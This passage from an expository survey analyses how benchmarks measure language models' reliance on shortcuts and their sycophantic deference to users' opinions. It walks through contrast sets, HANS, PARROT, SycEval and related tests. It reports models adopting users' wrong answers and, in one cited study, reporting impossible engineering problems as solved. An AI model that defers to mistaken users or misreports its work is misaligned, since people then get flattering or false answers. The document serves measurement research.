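For "correct" and "incorrect", the difference is 2.94 + 2.94 = 5.89, after rounding. The problem's difficulty doesn't affect this difference, and the comparison detects reliance even in a model that is far from ideal.

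The comparison cannot measure either shift separately. The difference between "correct" and "unsure" is zero, although each shifts the model by 2.94. A tester who used "unsure" as a neutral baseline would conclude that the user's approval had no effect. Deleting the opinion may not give a neutral baseline either, because the derivation covers only texts that could occur in the training data, and all of these contained an opinion.

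In a contrast set, the opinion stays the same and the content changes, so λ(s) cancels and the difference in log-odds depends only on the content. The shortcut shifts both predictions in the same direction, which can put one of them on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose the content justifies a 90% probability that a right solution is correct and a 10% probability that its wrong rewrite is correct. With the opinion "incorrect", the model's probabilities are 32% and 0.6%, so it rejects both and fails the pair.

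But now suppose the rewrite contains a subtle error and its content still suggests a 60% chance of being right. A model that ignores the opinion approves both versions and also fails the pair. To allow for such cases, the formula for the contrast gap needs a second term:

contrast gap = (r − r′) × (a − b) + loss of accuracy from harder content.

As before, r and r′ are the shares of items on which the user is right in the two test sets, and a and b are the model's accuracies when the user is right and when the user is wrong. A 12-point gap could come entirely from either term. It measures reliance only if the content is equally hard in both sets, which is one of the diagram's requirements. Matton and colleagues meet this condition by using the same 2,600 solutions in all their mathematics test sets and reassigning only the opinions. Testers who rewrite the questions must show separately that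 the rewrites are no harder.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The tester has to know the shortcut and its possible values. For example, editing the user's opinion does not show whether the model relies on the length of a solution.

The edits must also leave the content unchanged. Otherwise, f\* no longer cancels and the difference mixes two effects. This is easy for opinions, because one fixed sentence replaces another. To change gender in the biographies, Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus rewrite names, pronouns and titles, had a second model judge the result, and discarded rewrites that failed automatic checks. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), which uses similar edits for training, lists their quality and the choice of causal graph as open problems. Its edits still improved on the baselines after substantial deliberate corruption, but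 an edit that is useful for training may still not be clean enough for measurement.

The model assumes that content and opinion are unrelated among solutions with the same right answer. Matton and colleagues ensured this by assigning opinions at random within the right solutions and within the wrong ones. Real users' opinions would violate this assumption, because users notice obvious errors more often than subtle ones. Suppose they call 5% of right solutions incorrect, along with 99% of those with an obvious error and 50% of those with a subtle one. The opinion "incorrect" should then divide the odds that the solution is right by about 20 when the possible error is obvious, but only by 10 when it is subtle. Editing the opinion would still show that it matters, but no single λ would describe its effect.

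The derivation needs only the independence just described, so it still holds for mathematics, where the arrow from answer to content may seem backwards because the steps determine whether a solution is right. But Veitch and colleagues show that the direction matters for comparisons between subgroups. If the answer shapes the text, as when a reviewer chooses a star rating and then explains it, a counterfactually invariant model must give the same distribution of outputs for every shortcut value among items with the same right answer. If the text shapes the answer, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links the answer to the shortcut, the distribution must be the same for every shortcut value across all items, whatever their right answers. The two requirements generally conflict in ordinary data. A crossed design with equal numbers in every row avoids the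 conflict if the tester also assigns opinions without regard to content, because an invariant model then meets both.

Reading the shift as λ(s) also requires that the model has learned the frequencies in its training data. Mathematics poses a problem here because the content determines whether 17 × 6 = 102, so P(Y=1 | C) is exactly 1 and no finite λ could change the verdict. The formal conditions of Matton and colleagues require that any content could occur with either answer, which is impossible in arithmetic. The 90% belief in the example must therefore describe a grader of limited ability, with C standing for whatever that grader can extract from the solution.

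A shift towards the user can also come from rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a choice between two verdicts, this adds β times the difference in their rewards to the log-odds. If the reward favours agreement, changing the user's opinion changes this term too. A shortcut edit then measures the combined effect of training frequencies and the reward, without separating them.

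### When the user's opinion is evidence

Under the diagram's assumptions, λ(s) is the weight that Bayes' rule gives to the opinion as evidence. Among training solutions whose content justifies 90% confidence that they are right, but which the user calls incorrect, only 32% are right. A model that answers 32% is therefore well calibrated, and one that answers 90% is overconfident. When the test kept the link between opinion and correctness from training, the fine-tuned models of Matton and colleagues ranked a right solution above a wrong one about 96% of the time, compared with roughly 70% when the researchers averaged out the opinion's effect. Calling reliance on the opinion a fault therefore needs a further argument.

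Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers when given new information. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied the claim's source. The four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, followed experts and reference works far more often than users, and followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that it agrees to please the user. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from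 the user than from a neutral third party, so some of the effect is specific to the user.

A low sycophancy score may therefore reflect a general reluctance to change answers. In a further test, the model had first answered half of the questions wrong, and the added claim supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the same suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted users better, but it also failed to adopt most of the correct suggestions.

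A model can be sensitive to a source's reliability and still defer to it too much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, told models that an adviser with a stated accuracy had chosen one of two options, and compared the change in the models' confidence with Bayes' rule. A model that is 75% sure and meets disagreement from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should drop to 56% and keep its answer. The older models they tested, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which Bayes' rule does not justify.

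One reply to the objection is that the task is to judge the content, since users who want a solution checked already know their own opinion. Suppose the user thinks a solution is wrong but, as in the example, the content justifies odds of 9 to 1 that it is right. If the model reports those odds, the user can combine them with their own view and reach a 32% probability that the solution is right. If the model includes the user's view and reports 32%, a user who takes this as an independent judgement will count their own opinion twice and end up at 2.4%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which a Bayesian user who treats examples selected to fit their own hypothesis as independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

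The other reply is that the link between users' opinions and the correct answer may change once the model is in use. If the new users are right only half the time, their opinions carry no information about the answer, and a model that still answers 32% should answer 90%.

Neither reply covers every case. If nobody combines the model's verdict with the user's view, leaving out a reliable opinion loses accuracy. A shifting link between a cue and the correct label may also be a reason to re-weight the cue instead of ignoring it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) tests this with synthetic data in which a stable cue was right 75% of the time. A second cue was right 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets but 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 9.9% accuracy on the test set, and a method that used only the stable cue gave about 75%. The paper's method used the stable cue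 to guess labels for the test items, used those guesses to detect that the second cue had reversed, and reached 89.2%. This requires many items from the new setting, which a single conversation does not supply, but a system that regularly grades for the same people could learn how reliable their opinions are.

Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether a correlation is spurious for a particular use. They also prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor can discard information that is useful in every setting. For instance, enthusiastic reviewers may write more detailed reviews, and the detail makes those reviews more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that must be invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the detail that results from it.

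Some tests try to separate deference to the user from treating the user's opinion as evidence. *BASIL* compares a model's probability estimates when no one gives an opinion, when an unnamed third party gives one, and when the user gives the same one. It counts as sycophancy only the extra shift that occurs when the opinion comes from the user. This assumes that the user and the third party are equally reliable, although a user may know more about their own case.

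In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) instead chose 349 factual claims on which users were unlikely to have evidence that a model lacked, and removed prompts that supplied such evidence. For each claim, they measured how far the log-odds expressed in a model's replies moved when the user's did. A score of 20 means the model's log-odds moved a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, current flagship models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. On claims chosen this way, a user's opinion is little evidence of the truth, but the selection also excludes cases where the user knows something the model does not, such as their own symptoms.

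## Contrast sets built from existing test questions

The main contrast sets for language tasks differ in how well they separate reliance on a shortcut from the added difficulty of rewritten questions.

### Rewriting questions by hand

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets. For each dataset, researchers who knew it well, usually its creators, listed the abilities it was meant to test. They then made small edits to its test questions to target those abilities. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 edits.

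The editors worked without seeing any model's answers. Someone who sees a model's answers tends to write edits that target that model's weaknesses, which makes the set a poor test of other models. Gardner and colleagues also advised against automating the edits, because a program that can reliably edit a question so that its correct answer changes usually has to be able to do the task already.

They tested models that were at or near the best of their time. In the table, the DROP and Quoref scores measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the other scores are percentages correct.

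| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, rewritten | Flip consistency | People, original | People, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | counting and arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Quoref | working out whom a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
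| IMDb | judging whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum | judging whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| English parsing | finding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested | not tested |

The parsing result is the easiest to interpret. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the rewrite, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the rewrites right, but its consistency, the share of pairs with both sentences right, was 17.3%. It therefore got exactly one sentence right in 64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3 = 76.1% of pairs. Since there are usually only two plausible choices, it must have attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences in about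 three quarters of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied on "demanded talks with" and almost ignored what followed. If its errors on the two sentences had been independent, consistency would have been about 30%, so the pattern of errors is better evidence for a shortcut here than the fall in accuracy.

DROP had the largest fall. Some of its edits made the questions harder by adding a step to the calculation, while others reversed the meaning, such as by changing "shortest" to "longest", or changed the order of events. In a sample of 100 edited questions, the model scored 67.5 on those with added steps, 53.2 on those with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. Reordering adds no steps, but it breaks a pattern in the dataset, where questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. The lower score on reordered questions therefore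 favours the shortcut explanation, although only 25 of the sampled questions were reordered, and there are no separate scores for the original versions of each kind.

### What the human scores rule out

To check whether the rewrites were harder or badly labelled, the researchers answered at least 100 original and 100 rewritten questions from each of four datasets. Nobody answered questions they had edited themselves. On IMDb, human accuracy was 0.4 points lower on the rewritten reviews than on the originals, while the model's was 9.6 points lower. The small human drop makes it unlikely that many of the rewritten reviews were mislabelled or unclear. They could still be slightly harder, because with 100 reviews of each kind, chance alone moves the difference between the two human scores by about three points.

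On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1. If people and models find the same things hard, difficulty could account for almost half of the model's loss. But they may not, since an extra step of reasoning might only slow a careful reader by a few seconds but make a 2020 model answer wrongly. Human scores were also missing where they were most needed, on the three datasets with the largest falls: DROP, parsing and MC-TACO (a test of common sense about time).

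Even a one-word edit can spoil a question. *LANTERN* (2026), which alters questions and instructions from several current benchmarks, gives an example. The original prompt asks for a reply in all lowercase letters and adds that no capital letters are allowed. The edited version changes only "capital" to "lowercase", so it both asks for lowercase letters and forbids them. Failing this item does not show that a model relies on a shortcut, and having people answer it would have exposed the contradiction.

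A good score on a contrast set cannot confirm that a model has an ability, and it would mean even less if the model had trained on similar edits and learned the patterns in them. Gardner and colleagues therefore did not offer contrast sets as training data. An earlier test had already shown how a model can learn such patterns.

### HANS and the direction of errors

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that natural language inference models take a shortcut by assuming that a hypothesis follows from the premise whenever all its words appear there. In the training data of MNLI, a standard inference dataset, the hypothesis followed in 2,158 such pairs and did not in 261, so the shortcut was right 89% of the time.

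The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but it follows from the premise in just half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Some pairs test narrower versions of this word-overlap cue, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within it.

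All four models were nearly perfect when word overlap gave the right answer, but most of their scores were below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four on MNLI, scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50% rather than zero. Human scores on HANS support this. Online workers got 76% right, compared with 92% for workers in an earlier study of MNLI, so HANS was harder for people too. But they did about equally well when the hypothesis followed (75%) and when it did not (77%). Comparing the direction of errors is a stronger control than comparing averages because it remains useful when the new questions are harder.

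HANS is still not a crossed design, because it has no pairs without word overlap. Its sentences also share other properties, such as being short and simple, so a model that answered "entailment" whenever it saw such sentences would produce the same results. Good scores on MNLI show only that the models did not answer "entailment" to everything.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-like examples. The models then did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so could not solve some of the pairs. BERT's MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, but the original training data had provided little training signal for it.

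In a further experiment, the researchers left some sentence types out of the added examples. When they left out passive sentences whose hypothesis follows, BERT scored 0% on that type. The added examples still included passive sentences whose hypothesis does not follow, so BERT had probably learned to answer "no" whenever the premise was passive. If the researchers had tested only the sentence types they trained on, the original shortcut would have seemed fixed and they would have missed the new one.

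### One hundred models with the same ordinary score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT. On the ordinary test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average.

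The runs' scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where general word overlap gives the wrong answer. On the pairs that swap subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. The 2019 result of 0% on these swaps was therefore partly due to chance in one training run. Some other failures varied much less between runs. For example, no run got more than 4% right on passive sentences whose hypothesis does not follow.

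All 100 models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain why one got two thirds of the swaps right and another got none. Reliance on a shortcut varies between individual trained models and cannot be determined from the dataset or the ordinary test score. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the models that did well on these pairs and those that failed were also in separate regions of the space of possible parameter values.

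### Models that can use a shortcut but may not need it

Language models can often beat guessing on multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer options. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018, this shows that the options contain usable cues, but it doesn't show that a model depends on them when it also sees the question.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether the ability to answer from the options alone explains high leaderboard positions. Because good wrong options are hard to write, even for experts, the researchers built a contrast set by searching 7,611 existing questions from six commonsense datasets. They looked for pairs in which each question's right answer also appeared, in the same or similar words, among the other question's wrong options. If the right answers are "the sun" and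 "the rain", for instance, both questions can be given with just these two options. An algorithm then selected as many pairs as possible without using any question twice, which gave 410 pairs. A model that ignores the question picks the same option both times and gets one question in each pair right.

Three doctoral students compared 50 of these questions with versions made by pairing answers at random, and all three found the wrong options more plausible in the mined set. Balepur and Rudinger then tested twelve open models from six families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma. When shown only the answer options from the original questions, these models often scored above chance. If some models ranked high because of this ability, they should have fallen behind the others on the contrast set.

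The ranking hardly changed. Balepur and Rudinger measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs of models.

It was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only about four pairs changed order with five examples and about three with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the options were not the main reason for any model's rank.

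A model's ability to answer from the options alone can differ from its ability to answer with the question present. Without the question, the model has no other evidence, so even a weak cue in the options decides the answer. The question usually provides much stronger evidence, so in the log-odds model the same shift λ would rarely change the answer. In their results, models with higher ordinary scores also tended to do better from the options alone. Stronger models may be better at both tasks without their skill at answering from the options contributing to their ordinary scores.

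However, stable ranks do not rule out reliance on the options alone, because the order would also stay the same if all twelve models relied on them to the same extent. The accuracies put an upper limit on each model's reliance. If a model uses only the options on a share q of the pairs, it gets exactly one question right in each of those pairs, so its accuracy on the whole set is at most 1 − q ÷ 2. A score of 90% would limit q to 20%, but a score of 75% would allow q to be as high as 50%. Subtracting contrast accuracy from original accuracy would not measure reliance, because the original questions have up to eight options and the mined ones have two. The study is therefore good evidence that this shortcut does not distort the ranking, but weaker evidence about how much any one model uses it.

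### Newer models on the older tests

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5-11B on the 2020 contrast sets. The model's flip consistency was well above the 2020 results on Quoref, ROPES, MC-TACO and IMDb, but remained low on all but IMDb. Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset.

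Flan-T5's consistency was far below its score on the original questions. Part of that difference comes from the stricter scoring, so it is fairer to compare Flan-T5's consistency with that of the 2020 models. On BoolQ and DROP, Flan-T5 beat those models on the original questions without a matching gain in consistency. This suggests that the improvement did not come from better handling of the distinctions in the edits.

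Gupta and colleagues also trained 19 models on individual tasks and reported the best result on each challenge set among models that scored at least 85% on the ordinary test. The best model on the rewritten IMDb reviews got 95.7%, 0.3 points below its ordinary score. The best on the rewritten BoolQ questions got 79.3%, 9.9 points below its ordinary score. The best accuracy on HANS was 98.9% for the general word-overlap part but about 70% for the two narrower kinds of overlap.

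Both the model and its training data mattered. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on WANLI, an inference dataset built with more care than MNLI, did not fail on any part of HANS, although its ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested chat models from 2023 on Shortcut Suite, which includes 9,000 pairs from HANS. They reported accuracy separately for pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. The table shows some of their results for hypotheses that are complete clauses of the premise. The ordinary test has three equally common answers, so guessing gives about 33%.

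| Model | Prompt | Ordinary test | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | plain | 85.6% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | step by step | 81.3% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | plain | 54.3% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | step by step | 56.3% | 53.9% | 41.7% |
| Mistral-7B | plain | 49.4% | 48.8% | 75.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | with examples | 35.6% | 100% | 0% |

ChatGLM3-6B scored only 35.6% on the ordinary test, so its apparently perfect reliance on the shortcut may have another explanation. A model that answered "entailment" to almost every question would produce all three figures, whether or not it used overlap. Mistral-7B did better where the shortcut was wrong, so following the shortcut cannot explain its errors.

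Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. GPT-4's accuracy on these pairs rose by 14 points where the shortcut was wrong and hardly changed where it was right, which is a real improvement. LLaMA2-Chat-13B gained 41 points where the shortcut was wrong but lost 42 where it was right. Its balanced average stayed at about 48%, so the step-by-step prompt made it answer "entailment" less often without making it better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Reporting only worst-subgroup accuracy would have shown a rise from 0.8% to 41.7%.

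They also report that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless they reason step by step. The three LLaMA2 models followed this pattern when the prompt contained worked examples. Where the shortcut was wrong, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions scored 33.1%, 12.1% and 1.6% on these pairs. Without examples, the largest model did best, and the scores were 25.4%, 0.8% and 34.9%. GPT-4 outscored all three with both prompts.

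Other parts of the suite add text that doesn't change the correct answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when phrases such as "and green is not red" followed the hypothesis. Yuan and colleagues attribute this drop to a negation shortcut. But accuracy also fell to 67.4% after repeated additions such as "and red is red", which contain no negation, so part of the drop may come from the text being unusual. Separating the two effects requires a matched baseline edit.

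### When the table contradicts what the model knows

Knowledge from training can act as a shortcut. A model asked to read a football club's country from a table may answer correctly from memory if the table matches the real world. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) introduces ContraTable, a test for this problem. It uses a database of football transfers and a second version with the same structure but different facts, including the capitals of countries, the stadiums of clubs and the birth dates of players. Each of the 214 question templates has one version for each database, and the right answer always follows from the table supplied.

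Level 1 questions require reading one row of one table. Level 2 questions require following a link between tables, and Level 3 questions also require steps such as sorting by date or counting. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, had the following results.

| Level | Questions | Original database | Altered database | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 | 79 | 94.9% | 84.8% | 10.1 points |
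| 3 | 74 | 77.0% | 58.1% | 18.9 points |

Wang and Liu interpret this as a sign that models rely more on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. The matched design supports part of this interpretation because both versions of a question need the same steps. The number of steps therefore cannot by itself explain the lower accuracy on the altered version.

It can still explain why the gap grows. Let t be the share of questions the model can answer from the table. When it fails, suppose it answers from memory, and let m be the share of those failures in which memory supplies the real-world fact. That fact is right for the original database and wrong for the altered one. Accuracy is then t + (1 − t)m on the original and t on the altered version, so

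gap = (1 − t) × m.

At Level 2, GPT-5.4-Mini failed 12 of the 79 altered questions and scored eight questions higher on the original database. Under this explanation, memory supplied the correct original answer for eight of the 12 failed questions, so m is 67%. At Level 3, GPT-5.4-Mini failed 31 questions and memory supplied the original answer for 14 of them, so m is 45%. The gap grew from eight questions to 14 because GPT-5.4-Mini misread the tables more often, even though memory made up for a smaller share of the failures. The gap would then require both added difficulty and stored knowledge, and its growth would come from the difficulty.

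The same figures could also mean that the model reads the table correctly and then overrides it with a familiar fact. A third database with invented clubs and players would help distinguish these explanations, because memory could neither help nor hurt. Accuracy should be the same as on the altered database if memory only fills in after failures, and higher if memory overrides correct readings.

It is also uncertain whether memory causes all of the gap. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge, but they give no count. They leave two useful checks for future work: asking the questions without any tables, and counting how many wrong answers match the original database. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the second kind of check on mathematics problems. It changes one number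 so that the old answer becomes wrong, then counts how often the model still gives the old answer. If the new problem were merely harder, the model would be unlikely to give that answer.

Of the ten models, only GPT-5.4-Mini had a gap that grew at both steps. For six of the others, including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the gap was largest at Level 2. GPT-5.4-Mini's rise of 8.8 points from Level 2 to Level 3 has a standard error of at least 5.7 points, so it could be due to chance. Its 18.9-point gap at Level 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

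### Related tests on models from late 2026

Recent tests with a similar structure mostly use new tasks instead of the 2020 datasets. Kelly and colleagues built families of related easy prompts. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of single answers right, but it got all 16 answers right in only 73.7% of families. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on this stricter measure rose from 35.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 67.6% at its highest. Researchers therefore need to report the reasoning setting as well as the model's name when they give a result for a current model.

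*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) comes closer to a contrast set, because it pairs solvable engineering problems with impossible versions. On one set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three. A model that solves the solvable version may still misreport the impossible one. Claude Opus 5 first appeared to do better than Opus 4.8, but this advantage did not hold when the researchers collected new answers. They could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers vary a lot between runs.

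A related experiment controls for difficulty by asking the same model about the same content in two ways. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received 40 flawed designs for beams and disks. When asked only whether each design was feasible, it rejected all 40 and rejected no sound ones. When asked for a full answer, it accepted 21 of the 40. Difficulty detecting the flaws cannot explain those 21 errors, because the model had detected every flaw when asked directly. The error rate is not typical of current models, since the researchers had chosen models with room for improvement on these designs.

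## Benchmarks that vary the user's opinion and the right answer independently

Contrast sets change the question and keep the shortcut, whereas most sycophancy benchmarks keep an exam question fixed and change what the user says about it. The questions are then equally hard with and without the user's opinion. But if a benchmark leaves out some combinations of opinion and right answer, a model that relies on a shortcut can still score well.

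For a question with four options, a full crossed design pairs each possible right answer with each possible user suggestion, giving 16 combinations. Testers usually reduce these to two cases: the suggestion is right or it is wrong. How the model should respond also depends on what it would have answered without the suggestion, so testers also ask the question without one.

| | The user suggests the right answer | The user suggests a wrong answer |
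|---|---|---|
| **The model alone is right** | keep the answer | keep the answer |
| **The model alone is wrong** | change to the user's answer | do not adopt the user's answer |

A model that always follows the user fails in both cells on the right. A model that never changes its answer fails only when it is wrong and the user is right, so a benchmark without that combination cannot distinguish stubbornness from good judgement.

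### A test in which the user is always wrong

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Each model answered every question twice. The second prompt added a supposed expert's confident claim that a randomly chosen wrong option was correct. For a medical question, the expert might be an experienced physician.

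The main score is the follow rate, the share of questions where the model's second answer is the option the expert named. It was 4% for GPT-5, 80% for the much older GPT-4 and 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18% when the expert's claim was present, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

Çelebi and colleagues also sort each pair of answers into one of eight types. The last three columns give the number of questions.

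| First answer | Second answer | Name of the type | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | unchanged | robust correct | 1,191 | 238 | 39 |
| right | the expert's option | sycophantic compliance | 7 | 698 | 530 |
| right | another wrong option | eroded correctness | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| wrong | unchanged, and it is the expert's option | reinforced error | 35 | 125 | 230 |
| wrong | unchanged, and it is not the expert's option | stubborn error | 45 | 15 | 21 |
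| wrong | the expert's option | convergent error | 5 | 222 | 464 |
| wrong | another wrong option | confused drift | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| wrong | right | self-correction | 14 | 1 | 7 |

The follow rate counts sycophantic compliance, reinforced errors and convergent errors. But in a reinforced error, the model had already chosen the expert's option before it saw the claim, so its answer doesn't show that the claim influenced it. Reinforced errors make up 35 of GPT-5's 47 "follows". GPT-5 switched to the expert's option on 12 questions, or 0.9%, while GPT-4 switched on 920, or 71%, so the contrast between the two models remains.

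The distinction can reverse the order of models with closer scores. GPT-4o-mini has a slightly higher follow rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (18.4% against 17.2%), but it switched to the expert's option on fewer questions (8.1% against 12.7%). GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes on its own, and about a third of any model's mistakes will match a wrong option picked at random from three. The paper's "robust" score is one minus the follow rate, so it has the same flaw. GPT-4o-mini's robust score is 82%, although the model was right both times on only 58% of the questions.

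A model that never changed its answer would do very well on this test. GPT-5, for example, got 101 questions wrong at first. If it had kept every first answer, about 34 of those mistakes would have matched the expert's option by chance, giving it a follow rate of 2.6%, lower than that of any of the 22 models. A model that always rejected the expert's option would do even better. Its follow rate would be zero, and ruling out one wrong option would raise its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. Because every user in the test is wrong, the score would not show that such a model is useless to a user who is right.

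Çelebi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 followed the expert on 94% of questions about international law but on 43% of those about elementary mathematics. They suggest that models defer more where they are less certain, and that claims of authority influence them more in law and medicine. But each subject had its own expert claim, so the wording changed along with the subject. Using the same claims across all subjects would separate the two effects.

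### Adding suggestions that are right

A simple way to score a test that includes both right and wrong suggestions is to subtract the share of wrong suggestions the model accepts from the share of right ones it accepts. This measures how well the model tells right suggestions from wrong ones, so a model that accepts every suggestion or none scores zero, and one that accepts them at random scores about zero.

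Sinha's (2026) multiple-choice benchmark, *SycoBench-600*, measures how well a model withstands three kinds of pressure: an expression of doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. It also measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The benchmark has 600 items in eight domains and three levels of difficulty, and it words each kind of pressure in three ways so that the results do not depend on a single phrase. Sinha found that seven widely used assistants differed substantially on both measures, and that a model willing to change its answer is not necessarily selective about when it does so. The 600 items use only 272 distinct question stems, so estimates of uncertainty should resample whole stems rather than individual items.

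A model can be selective even when the user gives no reasons, because it can sometimes recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It may also be more certain of its right answers than its wrong ones, in which case the same pressure from the user will overturn more of the wrong ones. Selectivity therefore depends partly on what the model knows. Shapira and colleagues argue that testers should judge an update by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model that rejects a suggestion given without reasons makes no error, even if the suggestion is right.

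The choice of wrong suggestions matters too. When a model is wrong, the right answer is often its second choice, but a wrong option picked at random may be absurd. A model that accepts any plausible suggestion can then look selective. Shapira and colleagues made their test harder by having another model pick the most plausible wrong option.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematics and medical questions, then challenged their answers with rebuttals. Each rebuttal supported a wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if it was wrong. The design therefore covers the two combinations in which either the user or the model is right, but not both. The models changed to a right answer in 43.52% of cases, which Fanous and colleagues call progressive sycophancy, and to a wrong one in 14.66%, which they call regressive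 sycophancy.

The headline sycophancy rate of 58.19% combines cases where deferring to the user led to a correct answer with cases where it led to an incorrect one, and three quarters of them ended in correct answers. The rates for individual models, from 56.71% for ChatGPT to 62.47% for Gemini, are therefore weak evidence about which model defers too much.

The split into two directions is more informative, but its meaning depends on how often the models were right at first. If they were right half the time, they accepted 87% of the right rebuttals and 29% of the wrong ones, which is fairly selective. If they were right a quarter of the time, they accepted about 58% of both kinds and were not selective. To avoid this ambiguity, testers can divide changes to a wrong answer by the number of answers that were right at first, and changes to a right answer by the number that were wrong at first.

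Simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong answers to right ones, while rebuttals with citations produced the most changes from right to wrong. A model that gives weight to citations without checking them would behave this way.

When Yang and colleagues reused SycEval to study the stages of training, they scored only changes from right to wrong, because a change from wrong to right is "not clearly an error". This excludes the corrections that inflate the headline rate, but a training stage that made a model ignore users altogether would look like an improvement.

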